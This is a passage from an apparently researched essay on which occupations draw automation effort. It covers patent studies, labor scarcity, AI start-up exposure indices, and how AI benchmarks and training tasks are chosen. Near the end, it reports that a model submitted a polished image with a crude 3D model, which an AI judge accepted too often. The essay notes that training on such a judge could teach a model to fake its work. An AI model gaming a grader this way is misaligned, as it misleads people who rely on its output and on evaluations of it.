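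Occupations with many automation patents also tend to have many augmentation patents. Between 1980 and 2018, the correlation between the two across occupations was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Autor and colleagues expected this, because in their model a rise in demand for an occupation's output makes both kinds of invention more profitable. But they acknowledge that their method may not separate the two kinds cleanly. The same pattern could also arise because some occupations' work is easier to invent for. Clergy, for example, had few patents of either kind, and it is hard to think of a machine that more demand for their work would have produced.

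### Whether size or demand predicts patents

In their main analysis, Autor and colleagues estimate how patents affect the number of new job titles, such as "wind turbine technician", that appear in an occupation. They include occupation size only as a control. When they left it out, the estimated effects of both automation and augmentation patents increased. That would happen if large occupations had both more new titles and more matching patents, so the result hints at a link between size and patents. It doesn't show how strong the link is or whether size is the cause.

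Autor and colleagues also studied two shifts in demand for some occupations' work that were not caused by invention. Competition from Chinese imports reduced demand for occupations concentrated in the affected industries, and the changing age structure of the US population raised demand for others. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations where demand fell and faster where it rose. Occupations with 10 percent more exposure to the population change added titles about 1.8 percent faster.

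These results concern new kinds of human work. Autor and colleagues found essentially no correlation from 1980 to 2018 between how much an occupation gained from the population change and how many augmentation patents it had. Demand growth helps explain new job titles for housekeepers, waiters and practical nurses, while patents mainly explain new titles for electrical engineers and computer systems analysts. If growing demand strongly attracted inventors, the occupations that gained most should also have had more augmentation patents, so the lack of correlation is some evidence against a strong market-size effect. It isn't a direct test, because differences in demand growth may have been small compared with differences in how easy each kind of work was to improve.

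The evidence for technological opportunity is more direct. Autor and colleagues found that, across 119 classes of technology, a class with 10 percent more breakthroughs had about 4 percent more patents two decades later, even after accounting for its other patents. Heavy patenting didn't predict more breakthroughs a decade later. Part of the first result follows from the definition, since a patent counts as a breakthrough only if later patents resemble it, but they look for that resemblance over ten years and the effect lasts for twenty. Occupations whose work was close to earlier breakthroughs also matched more patents later. Chemistry produced many of the breakthroughs between 1920 and 1960, and electronics and information technology dominated after that. Neither shift followed from a change in which occupations had the largest wage bills.

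Another reason to be careful with any correlation between patents and wage bills is that patents change the wage bill. Autor and colleagues estimate that 10 percent more exposure to augmentation patents raises an occupation's wage bill by about 0.4 percent over a decade, and that 10 percent more exposure to automation patents lowers it by about 0.3 percent. A large market may therefore be partly a result of invention, as with Schmookler's industries.

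The smallest occupations barely figure in this work. To follow occupations from 1980 to 2018, Autor and colleagues combined jobs into 306 categories, compared with about 830 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey. Their estimates also give more weight to occupations with more workers. The main results hold without the weights, but occupations that were merged with similar ones still can't be examined separately.

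### When workers become scarce

Three studies use changes in the supply or cost of labor to test the theory of labor scarcity, which predicts that a shortage of workers encourages inventions that replace them.

In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) found that a scarcity of younger workers encouraged automation. Factories depend heavily on workers under 56 for manual production, and as a population ages, there are fewer of them for every older worker. They compared the rise in each country's ratio of older to younger workers between 1990 and 2025, using forecasts for the later years, with its growth in industrial robots from 1993 to 2014. Workers could migrate in response to job opportunities and change the ratio, so they also made estimates using only the part of aging that birth rates from 1950 to 1984 could predict.

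A 10-point rise in the ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Aging accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. If the United States had been aging like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between them would have been half as large.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at exports and patents, because a country can buy robots without inventing them. Their estimates imply that a 20-point rise in the ratio, about the difference between Germany and the United States, increases robot exports by 94 percent relative to exports of other industrial inputs. Faster-aging countries also patented more automation technology. There was no similar pattern for other kinds of technology, which makes it less likely that aging countries were just more inventive in general.

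Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robot adoption was related to the age of the workforce but not its size. A decline in the number of younger workers went with more robots, and a rise in the number of older workers had a similar effect. After accounting for age, they found no relationship between population growth and robot adoption. But a country's population is a poor measure of a robot maker's market, because robot makers export. The opportunity to automate also mattered, since aging had a stronger effect in industries where more of the work was suitable for automation.

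In *Automating Labor* (2021), Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues studied how wages affect automation patents. They used keywords to identify automation patents in machinery. For each company with such patents, they estimated the wages its customers paid, based on the countries where the company had patented before. A 1 percent rise in low-skill wages led to roughly 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. Higher wages for high-skilled workers tended to reduce the number of patents, perhaps because employers need skilled people to run the machines.

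An elasticity of 2 to 5 is higher than the wage bill alone would explain, because a 1 percent rise in wages increases the wage bill by only 1 percent if headcount stays the same. The employer's saving from automation can grow much faster because it is the difference between the wage and the cost of the machine. If a worker earns $40,000 and a machine that does the same job costs $30,000 a year, a 1 percent raise increases the saving from $10,000 to $10,400, or by 4 percent. Radiologists were a better target than hotel desk clerks for the same reason.

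The third study concerns the Bracero program, which brought Mexican workers to US farms for seasonal work until the end of 1964. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023), Shmuel San used a text search to assign patents to crops. After the program ended, patents rose sharply for crops that had relied heavily on these workers, compared with other crops. The increase was larger for technologies related to labor-intensive tasks. San studied a single policy change, so the result is a difference between crops, not an elasticity with respect to wages.

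Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research by Michael Clemens and colleagues, who found that farmers also responded, by adopting mechanical harvesters and switching to crops that were easier to mechanize. Clemens and colleagues found that ending the program did not measurably raise farm wages. Farms that lost workers without paying the others more would have had a smaller wage bill, yet inventors became more interested in their crops. Inventors may have been responding to the wages farmers would have had to pay without the machines. In that case, the wage bill after automation understates the incentive that led to it.

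All three studies provide evidence that automation follows scarcity of workers more than headcount. The evidence for scarcity over the wage bill is weaker, because a shortage can raise or lower the wage bill. The studies also don't show that small occupations attract automation. Watch repairers are few, but they are scarce only if employers want more of them than they can find at the current wage. Factory workers and farmhands are large groups, and a shortage among them leaves a market worth many times the wage bill of a niche occupation.

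### AI patents and what they leave out

Recent research on AI and occupations relies less on patents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés to find employees who were building AI applications and what each application did, then compared these descriptions with O\*NET tasks. This method includes software that companies never patented and links each application to an employer that was using it. Exposure to AI was highest for workers around the 90th percentile of pay.

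Here too, it is hard to tell whether AI is aimed at an occupation because the pay is high or because AI is good at desk work. Hampole and colleagues mention that companies may direct AI at occupations where workers are scarce, but like Kogan and colleagues, they treat this as something to correct for. Because large companies use more AI, a trade made up of small shops may hardly appear in the data. The data also end in 2023, before generative AI had spread very far.

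The choice of measure can change which occupations seem to be targets. In July 2026, Steele and Cruz's *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compared Webb's patent scores with five other projections of AI exposure and found marked differences. Their own measure uses records of what people asked Claude and ChatGPT to do, which are evidence of how people use AI, not of what inventors set out to build.

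Even a close match between a patent and an occupation doesn't prove that the inventor had the occupation in mind. For example, Autor and colleagues' program classifies a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat may well have reduced their work, but the inventor's revenue depended on the market for coats, not on what these workers earned. Many AI patents are probably like this, since a method for recognizing images or summarizing text could match dozens of occupations without anyone having considered their wage bills.

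Many AI products never appear in patent data. An inventor has to describe an invention publicly to patent it, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can often keep the important parts secret instead. US courts have also been stricter about software patents since 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer isn't enough to qualify. A small developer that adapts a general model for court reporters may have little to patent and little money for lawyers. Counting patents could therefore make small occupations look more neglected than they are.

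The descriptions of work can also be out of date. Autor and colleagues measured automation throughout 1980 to 2018 using job descriptions from a dictionary published in 1977. Patent data are also delayed, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. As of December 2026, most applications filed since mid-2025 are still secret, including many for products built on the latest models.

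None of these studies regresses the number of AI patents matched to an occupation on that occupation's wage bill. A rough version would be easy, since Webb's method produces a score for each occupation and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay. A convincing version would need wage bills from before the patents, a separate measure of how easy each occupation's work is to automate, and changes in some wage bills that were unrelated to technology. The import competition and population changes that Autor and colleagues used to study job titles could provide those changes in wage bills.

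## Which occupations venture-funded start-ups target

Start-ups' product descriptions record inventions sooner than patents do, because a young company has to describe its product to find customers. *Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026) uses these descriptions to build the AI Startup Exposure index, which scores each occupation by how many AI start-ups have a product that could do some of its work. All the start-ups were funded by Y Combinator, a US investor that accepts roughly 1 percent of applicants to its three-month program.

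### How the index works

Fenoaltea and colleagues paired each of 958 companies that Y Combinator had funded between 2005 and March 2024 and tagged as AI-related with each of 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, which splits some occupations more finely than the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. This gave about 973,000 pairs. For each pair, they gave Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, the company's description and O\*NET's short summary of the occupation. They then prompted it for a yes or no on whether the product could help "directly replace humans in performing some of the described job's tasks".

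An occupation's score is the share of companies for which the answer was yes. One replaceable task is enough for a yes, so a high score doesn't mean AI could do the whole job. The researchers put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 in their charts, so a score of 0.8 there may not mean 80 percent of companies.

In a sample checked by hand, 95 percent of the model's answers were correct. That is accurate enough for comparing large occupations, but it could be a serious problem for niche ones. Suppose ten of the 958 companies have a product for a small trade, and the model gets 5 percent of all answers wrong. It would find nine or ten of those companies and wrongly add about 47 others. In practice the errors are probably uneven, since even a weak model is unlikely to match accounting software to floor layers.

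The index first appeared in a December 2024 preprint (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2024). For the 2026 version, Fenoaltea and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once with 830 European AI start-ups and once with GPT-4o, a stronger model, and got similar results. The company data still end in March 2024, so the index leaves out more than two years of start-ups, including most of those that build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own).

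In the preprint, Fenoaltea and colleagues explain that their question lets the model count occupations a company never mentions. If a start-up makes self-driving cars, for example, the model can count school bus drivers as exposed. They also asked whether the product was "designed to" replace people in the job, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97. Either few matches resemble the school bus example, or the model didn't distinguish much between the two wordings.

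If it didn't, a product for customer service would probably also count toward correspondence clerks, whether or not its founders had those clerks in mind. The index is therefore better evidence of which occupations start-ups' products could reach than of which ones the founders meant to target.

### The highest and lowest scores

General office clerks have the highest score. The preprint also lists data scientists, interviewers, computer and information systems managers, executive secretaries, and market research analysts among the most exposed. The least exposed include clergy, acupuncturists, pediatric surgeons, terrazzo workers (who lay decorative floors), nurse anesthetists, and airline pilots.

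The clerks may rank first partly because of how O\*NET describes them. The summary there calls their duties "too varied and diverse" to fit any specific clerical occupation, and mentions answering telephones, bookkeeping, typing and filing. Almost any office software could help with at least one of these tasks.

To explain the low scores, Fenoaltea and colleagues compare their start-up index with an older one by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which scores occupations by how well AI can perform the abilities they require. Lawyers and database administrators use similar abilities, such as deductive reasoning, and score nearly the same on the older index. On the start-up index, database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05.

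Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the high stakes of the work. Start-ups avoid some occupations, such as surgery, because mistakes can do serious harm, and others, such as judging, because people object to leaving ethical decisions to a machine. If this is right, better technology would eventually bring start-ups into surgery, but they would enter judging only if public attitudes also changed.

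The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Among occupations in the top third of the older index, critical thinking is a crucial skill in about 65 percent of those that start-ups target least, compared with 25 percent of those they target most. But a job can require critical thinking without being dangerous or ethically sensitive. O\*NET also rates how serious a worker's mistakes would be, and those ratings would test the explanation more directly.

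The finding about education is less clear in the 2026 article than in the preprint. In the preprint, Fenoaltea and colleagues emphasized that among occupations with the same theoretical exposure, start-ups were less likely to target those that require the most education. In the article, they still say this about specialized professions, but they also report that in the top third of the older index, highly educated occupations have the highest median score, with wide variation.

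Airline pilots don't fully fit the explanation either. Their work is high-stakes, but the preprint attributes their low score mostly to existing aircraft automation, which leaves less for a start-up to add. A low score can therefore mean that others have already automated part of the job.

### Would market size produce the same ranking?

Fenoaltea and colleagues don't compare their scores with wage bills. The table does so roughly for ten occupations.

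| Occupation | Start-up exposure | US wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | Highest | More than $78 billion |
| Computer and information systems managers | Among the highest | $129 billion |
| Market research analysts | Among the highest | $81 billion |
| Interviewers | Among the highest | Less than $10 billion |
| Database administrators | About 0.8 | Less than $10 billion |
| Lawyers | About 0.05 | $140 billion |
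| Airline pilots | Among the lowest | More than $20 billion |
| Nurse anesthetists | Among the lowest | More than $10 billion |
| Pediatric surgeons | Among the lowest | Less than $1 billion |
| Terrazzo workers | Among the lowest | Less than $1 billion |

The exact wage bills use Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025. The figure for office clerks is a lower bound. Their mean pay is $46,420, according to the Bureau's *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*, and they must outnumber software developers, who rank fifteenth by headcount. The other limits use approximate headcounts, which are enough to show the order of magnitude.

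Market size fits the two ends of the table fairly well, but other explanations fit them equally well. The top three occupations all have very large wage bills, and the bottom two are niche occupations. However, workers in the top three also do most of their work on computers, while terrazzo workers do manual labor. Pediatric surgeons have the highest mean pay of any occupation, at $502,050, but it would take almost 2,000 of them on US payrolls to bring their wage bill to $1 billion. Start-ups could be avoiding pediatric surgery because the market is small, because mistakes are dangerous or because software can't perform operations.

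The middle of the table is harder to explain by market size. Lawyers' wage bill is more than ten times that of database administrators, but lawyers score about a sixteenth as high. Nurse anesthetists and pilots also score low despite wage bills far above the niche threshold.

But a specialized profession can score low on the index and still have plenty of AI products, because most start-ups make something else. If 5 percent of the 958 companies have a product that could do some of a lawyer's work, that is about 48 companies. Occupations score higher when their work resembles what many different products do, as office clerks' work does.

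The table shows that wage bills alone wouldn't produce this ranking. It can't show how strongly market size affects which occupations start-ups target, because it includes only ten occupations, most of them from the extremes of the ranking.

### Start-ups that build robots

Manual occupations could score low simply because most AI start-ups sell software. Fenoaltea and colleagues therefore used the same method to build a second index from only companies with robotics-related tags. Several manual occupations that score low on the main index score high on this one, particularly those that require little education. Occupations that require the most education score low on both.

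The preprint includes only 103 robotics companies, so each one changes an occupation's score by about a percentage point. Office clerks also score high on this index, although their work is hardly physical. Fenoaltea and colleagues explain that most of the robotics companies also make AI software, and that the model counted the software by itself. The choice of tags may have added to the problem, because one of them, "Robotic Process Automation", usually refers to programs that copy data between office systems, with no robot involved.

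Despite these problems, the robotics index suggests that manual workers score low on the main index partly because of the kind of product it counts. A terrazzo worker's low score is weak evidence that the occupation's market is too small to attract start-ups, because carpenters and construction laborers also do work that software can't do by itself, and their markets are far larger.

### Start-ups and researchers compared

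Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a more recent count in *JobBench*, which introduces a test of AI agents on professional work. They used a language model to classify 2,283 AI companies funded by Y Combinator up to early 2026 and 3,516 research papers on AI agents by which of 35 occupations, if any, each was relevant to, based on company descriptions and paper summaries. Of these, 2,089 companies and 2,932 papers matched at least one occupation.

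The model could choose only from those 35 occupations, which are about 4 percent of the 830 in the Bureau's survey, and it matched 92 percent of the companies to them. If a company sold software to court reporters, the model had to match it to a similar occupation on the list or leave it out. The researchers also chose the 35 partly for their large wage bills. The 92 percent figure therefore doesn't show that start-ups are concentrated in a few occupations, or how many serve small ones, though the 194 unmatched companies may include some that do.

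Comparing start-ups with researchers is more useful, because both work with the same technology but only start-ups need paying customers. Start-ups gave a larger share of their attention than researchers did to customer service representatives (by 4.6 percentage points) and financial managers (by 4.4 points). Both occupations have large wage bills, $121 billion and $157 billion respectively. Researchers gave a larger share to computer and information research scientists, by 20.5 points.

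This is some of the better evidence that revenue affects what start-ups build. If start-ups followed only technological opportunity, their choices would probably look more like the researchers'. But academics have other reasons to study computer science, including that many of them are computer scientists. Because academics give so much attention to that one occupation, start-ups necessarily give relatively more to others. If 20.5 points were spread evenly over the other 34 occupations, each would get about 0.6 points. The gaps for customer service and financial management are much larger, so this effect alone probably doesn't explain them.

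Li, Feng and colleagues also found that start-ups were somewhat more common in occupations where AI agents did worse on the team's test, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation for the number of papers per occupation was −0.15, which could easily be chance with only 35 occupations.

This is only weak evidence against the theory that start-ups go where AI works best. The main version of the test has only 65 tasks for the 35 occupations, fewer than two each, so an occupation's result depends heavily on which tasks it happened to get. Start-ups may also avoid work that a general model already does well, because customers can buy the model directly. In that case the best opportunities would be in work just beyond what general models can do.

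### What workers want automated

Start-ups might also choose tasks that workers are glad to give up, since a product that users hate is hard to sell. In early 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks, and asked 52 AI specialists how well it could do them. Their study, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They then used a language model to match Y Combinator companies to the tasks.

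About 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate, which Shao and colleagues call a critical mismatch. But workers felt positive about automating only 46.1 percent of the tasks. If they had little desire to automate the other 53.9 percent, a company choosing tasks at random would choose one of those more than half the time. By that standard, start-ups slightly favored the tasks that workers wanted automated.

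The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between tasks that AI could do well and tasks that it couldn't, or between tasks that workers wanted automated and tasks that they didn't. As with JobBench, current AI ability doesn't seem to predict well which tasks start-ups target. Workers' wishes may matter little because the employer usually pays for the software, and an employer may want to automate a task because workers like spending time on it.

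The five occupations with the most matches all involve software or business data:

- computer and information systems managers
- computer programmers
- computer systems engineers and architects
- software quality assurance analysts and testers
- business intelligence analysts

Founders of software companies know this work from the inside, so Schmookler's argument about who happens upon a problem applies to them too.

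Small occupations are mostly missing here as well. The researchers started with 287 occupations whose work is done largely on computers and kept only those with at least ten respondents. Rare occupations were the most likely to have fewer than ten.

### Why investors prefer large markets

In the 2026 article, Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge that venture investments "rely on an implicit evaluation of market size", along with likely adoption. This describes what investors intend, and the study doesn't measure the size of any start-up's market. Still, stakes and ethics can't be the whole explanation for the ranking, because companies with small markets may never have entered the data.

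Y Combinator's investment terms show roughly how large a market has to be. It typically pays $500,000 for 7 percent of a company, which values the company at about $7 million. Most start-ups fail. If one in ten succeeds and the others end up worthless, the successful one has to be worth about $71 million for the investor to break even.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a seller's annual income was 1 percent of an occupation's wage bill. The results below use that figure and also assume that a company is worth ten times its annual income.

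| Occupation served | Seller's income per year | Value of a successful company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| Radiologists | $102 million | $1 billion |
| Court reporters | $10 million | $101 million |
| Watch and clock repairers | $0.9 million | $9 million |

On these assumptions, an occupation needs a wage bill of about $710 million for the investor to break even. Court reporting would be worth trying to automate, but watch repair would not. In practice, investors hope for much more than breaking even. According to Fenoaltea and colleagues, Y Combinator has funded more than 4,000 companies with a combined value of over $600 billion, and more than 50 of them have been worth at least $1 billion. An occupation would need a wage bill of about $10 billion to produce a $1 billion company.

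A company can get around this limit by selling to several occupations or in several countries. A company that doesn't need investors can also do well on much less revenue, as many small firms that sell software to tradespeople do. For example, $900,000 a year from watch repairers might support a company of three or four people. Venture-funded start-ups should therefore favor large markets more strongly than makers of AI products in general do, and their absence from a niche is weak evidence that nobody serves it.

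Generative AI may be lowering the minimum market size that a venture-funded start-up needs. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that after the release of ChatGPT, venture investors shifted toward smaller and more frequent investments, and more new companies appeared. A company that needs less money can repay it from a smaller market. But the shift could also just add competitors in the large markets.

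Start-up formation has also risen most where the technology is useful. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found 20 percent more start-up formation in industries whose tasks are more exposed to generative AI. A growing share of the new companies sell AI products or services, and many are in regions with little venture capital. This supports the theory of technological opportunity, although exposed industries also tend to pay well. The study compares industries, so it can't show whether any of the new companies serve small occupations.

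Sectors show a similar pattern. When Fenoaltea and colleagues averaged their occupation scores by industry, information, professional services and finance were among the highest, and construction and agriculture were among the lowest. But their index counts every start-up equally, whether it has raised $500,000 or $500 million, so it would not show if investors put much larger sums into products for large occupations.

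### What a proper test would need

Fenoaltea and colleagues have published their scores, so anyone could compare them with the Bureau's wage bills for several hundred occupations. A stronger test would count only the companies that name an occupation's members or their employers as customers. That would separate start-ups that aim at a small occupation from those whose products happen to suit it. As with patents, the wage bills should predate the inventions, so for generative AI they should come from before 2022. The test should also treat headcount and pay as separate variables.

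Economists could account for how much of an occupation's work AI can do by using ratings from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau used five outside sources to sort every occupation in its employment projections into four levels of AI exposure. Two of these sources measure how people use AI, which may partly result from the products start-ups have built. The other three measure potential exposure, so they would be safer to use. O\*NET's ratings of how serious mistakes are could be used to measure the stakes. Licensing rules and similarity to larger occupations would also matter.

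The sample would have to include occupations with no start-ups, unlike the industries that Scherer dropped, because the competing estimates of the market-size effect differ most for these occupations. Suppose 200 start-ups serve a large occupation. An occupation with a thousandth of its wage bill and equally automatable work should have about 40 start-ups if the elasticity is 0.23, but probably none if it is 1. Searching by hand for companies that serve a few dozen niche occupations would be enough to distinguish between these two elasticities.

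## How AI laboratories choose the work they train and test on

Most AI start-ups build on models that a few laboratories train. The tasks the laboratories use to train and test those models therefore influence which occupations a start-up can serve. The laboratories publish little about their training tasks but more about their tests, known as benchmarks. OpenAI chose the occupations for one prominent benchmark largely by the total wages paid in each.

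### How OpenAI picked 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe a test of how well AI models do professional work. The OpenAI team chose the occupations in three steps:

1. They took every sector that contributed more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified, and together they produced about 76 percent of GDP.
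2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and kept only occupations whose work is mostly digital.
3. In each sector, they picked the five remaining occupations with the highest total pay. Retail has only four, which makes 44 in all.

GPT-4o labeled each O\*NET task as digital or not. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were, with frequent and important tasks weighted more heavily. This presumably ruled out home health and personal care aides, whose wage bill would otherwise have put them second in the health sector. Registered nurses counted as digital, which suggests that GPT-4o applied the label generously.

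The 44 occupations are about 5 percent of the 831 that the team considered. Their workers earn about $3 trillion a year, or roughly 28 percent of all US wages. None of those listed is a niche occupation, since even the smallest, concierges, has a wage bill of $1.8 billion.

The team chose occupations within each sector, so the list includes some smaller digital occupations and leaves out some larger ones. It includes concierges because real estate makes up 13.8 percent of GDP but employs few people in large digital occupations. It leaves out market research analysts, who have a wage bill of $81 billion, probably because professional services already had five larger occupations.

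Total pay also had no effect on how many tasks an occupation received. Each received 30, or 1,320 in all, although the total pay of general and operations managers is about 265 times that of concierges.

The cost of writing tasks doesn't explain why small occupations are missing. At median wages, the average task takes $391 of a professional's time, so 30 tasks take about $12,000. Even if writing and reviewing them cost ten times as much, the total would be about 0.1 percent of the combined annual pay of watch and clock repairers.

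Finding experts could be harder in small occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues used at least five professionals per occupation and accepted fewer than 10 percent of applicants. At that rate, finding five would take more than 50 applicants, and 50 is almost a quarter of the wood patternmakers on US payrolls.

### Other ways to choose the work

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They dropped 21, including those that require physical work or whose results are hard to judge in a web browser. They posted one job in each of the other 43, regardless of how much clients spend on that kind of work, and bought finished projects from freelancers who responded. They also looked for projects in uncommon kinds of work, whereas choosing by market size would favor common ones. The final test has 240 projects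 in 23 categories.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 tasks in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science for *$OneMillion-Bench*. They value each task by multiplying the hours a senior expert would need by the market wage. Pay therefore determines how much a task counts, but there is no sign that they used a formula to choose the five fields.

The JobBench benchmark, whose start-up counts appeared earlier, selects occupations by workers' wishes as well as pay. Li and colleagues kept occupations whose workers rated their desire for automation above 3 on a five-point scale, then ranked them by total wages. They also dropped tasks that couldn't be done digitally or graded. An occupation with high total wages could therefore be excluded because its workers had too little desire for automation.

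| Benchmark | How its makers chose the work | What they used pay for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Large sectors, then digital occupations | Ranking occupations within a sector |
| Remote Labor Index | One job post per suitable freelance category | Recording what each project cost |
| $OneMillion-Bench | Five professional fields | Pricing each task |
| JobBench | Occupations whose workers want automation | Ranking the occupations that remained |

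GDPval's graders compare an AI model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. When GDPval launched in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time. By the time Li and colleagues published JobBench in 2026, the leading GDPval scores were above 70 percent. The best score on JobBench was 45.9 percent.

On the Remote Labor Index, AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best success rate was 2.5 percent at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate has since risen to 15.8 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

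The scores differ so much partly because GDPval's instructions are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on tests like these wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions.

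A newer test from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives the model only a brief request for each task (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, *DAYJOB*, 2026). Its 130 healthcare and finance tasks would each take a professional about two working days. An attempt passes only if it meets all of roughly 50 criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing on about 24 percent of its attempts in each field. Both fields are large, so the test can't show whether AI does worse in small occupations.

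### Paying professionals to write training tasks

Benchmarks measure what a model can do. To improve a model, laboratories need many more tasks, and they buy some of them from companies that hire professionals.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a former content marketer, identified as Katya, who was hired by the company Mercor after she lost work to AI. The advertisement that led her there offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and rubrics, which are detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project paused two days after she started and was soon canceled.

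Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting company and switched to training data because so many AI developers asked it for experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients. The company now pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $130 a day per contractor and would total about $1.5 billion over a year if the rate holds. The laboratories presumably pay more, since Mercor must cover its own costs. Across all suppliers, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on expert-written standards, according to 凤凰网.

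Data companies recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and software engineers, some at more than £100 an hour, according to SmarterArticles' *The Redundant Expert* (2026), a self-published essay. Film and television writers and editors do this work too. Nearly all of these professions are large or well paid, as the market-size argument predicts. But Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Data companies may hire from some professions partly because many people in them need work.

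The industry could easily afford a small test for every occupation in the country. If a task costs $1,000 to write and review, Mercor's contractors could produce about 4,000 a day. At that rate, 30 tasks for each of the 831 occupations would take about a week.

Training could cost far more, at $10 million for an occupation that needed 10,000 such tasks. If a seller earns 5 percent of one year's wage bill over a system's lifetime, as assumed earlier, the occupation would need an annual wage bill of $200 million to cover that cost. The wage bill for correspondence clerks is just large enough, but the one for watch repairers is too small.

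AI could reduce this cost by writing the tasks itself. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested AI agents at this job and found that a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, including failed attempts. At the higher price, 10,000 tasks would cost $277,000, and the required wage bill would fall to about $5.5 million, low enough for even wood patternmakers to qualify. However, a usable task may not teach a model much about a trade whose members have written little down.

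Buying existing work can also be cheap. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of past projects, although the projects in the final test had originally cost an average of $633. This works for a small occupation if its members produce digital files and are free to sell them. 3D animators often meet both conditions, but watch repairers don't because their finished work is a physical object.

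### Software gets more attention than its pay would predict

Software developers hold about 1 percent of US jobs and earn 2.3 percent of US pay. They have the third-largest wage bill in the earlier table, so the market-size argument predicts that AI laboratories will give them a lot of attention, but not that they will get much more than managers do.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 O\*NET occupations. They sampled 10,288 of the tasks and had GPT-5 match them to kinds of work. In a check of 90 tasks, people agreed with about 90 percent of the matches.

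Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, received by far the most attention. Wang and colleagues put its share of US employment at 7.6 percent. Three other groups of occupations received very little attention, although most of their work is digital. The last column of the table gives a minimum for each group's share of US pay, because it counts only one or two of the group's occupations.

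| Group | Share of benchmark examples | Share of work that is digital | Share of US pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% | At least 4.4% (general and operations managers) |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% | At least 1.3% (lawyers) |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% | At least 0.6% (industrial and mechanical engineers) |

Management provides the strongest evidence here against the market-size argument. General and operations managers alone earn almost twice as much in total as software developers, and most management work happens on computers. If benchmark makers chose tasks by total pay, or even by total pay for digital work, they would have written many more management tasks.

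Personal care and service work, which is poorly paid and mostly physical, is also underrepresented in AI benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers choose work mainly for convenience, favoring tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results.

### Why software comes first

A computer can test whether a program works. This matters most for reinforcement learning, which can take a great many attempts. Expert reviews for GDPval took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 each in the experts' time. At that rate, grading a million attempts would cost $86 million, while running a million software tests would usually cost very little.

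AI can grade other kinds of work, but not always reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human judgments of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge would have noticed only by opening the model. Training an AI on such a judge's verdicts could teach it to fake its work.

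The way people check results can exclude even some software work. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the programming that users of a website don't see, because people couldn't easily evaluate it in a browser. The same work suits a benchmark that uses automatic tests.

Some of the largest benchmarks in the comparison by Wang and colleagues have little to do with programming. WebShop, in which an agent shops in a simulated online store, has 12,251 tasks, while the public part of GDPval has 220. Few people shop online for a living, but a program can check whether the agent bought the right item. This suggests that benchmark makers are drawn to tasks that are easy to check, even when the wage bill for that work is small.

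Plentiful data is another likely reason that laboratories choose programming. Programmers publish a great deal of code, along with records of how they fixed bugs. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, draws its 2,294 tasks from such records. Managers and lawyers mostly keep their documents private. Published code often comes with its own tests, so it is hard to separate the effect of plentiful data from that of easy checking.

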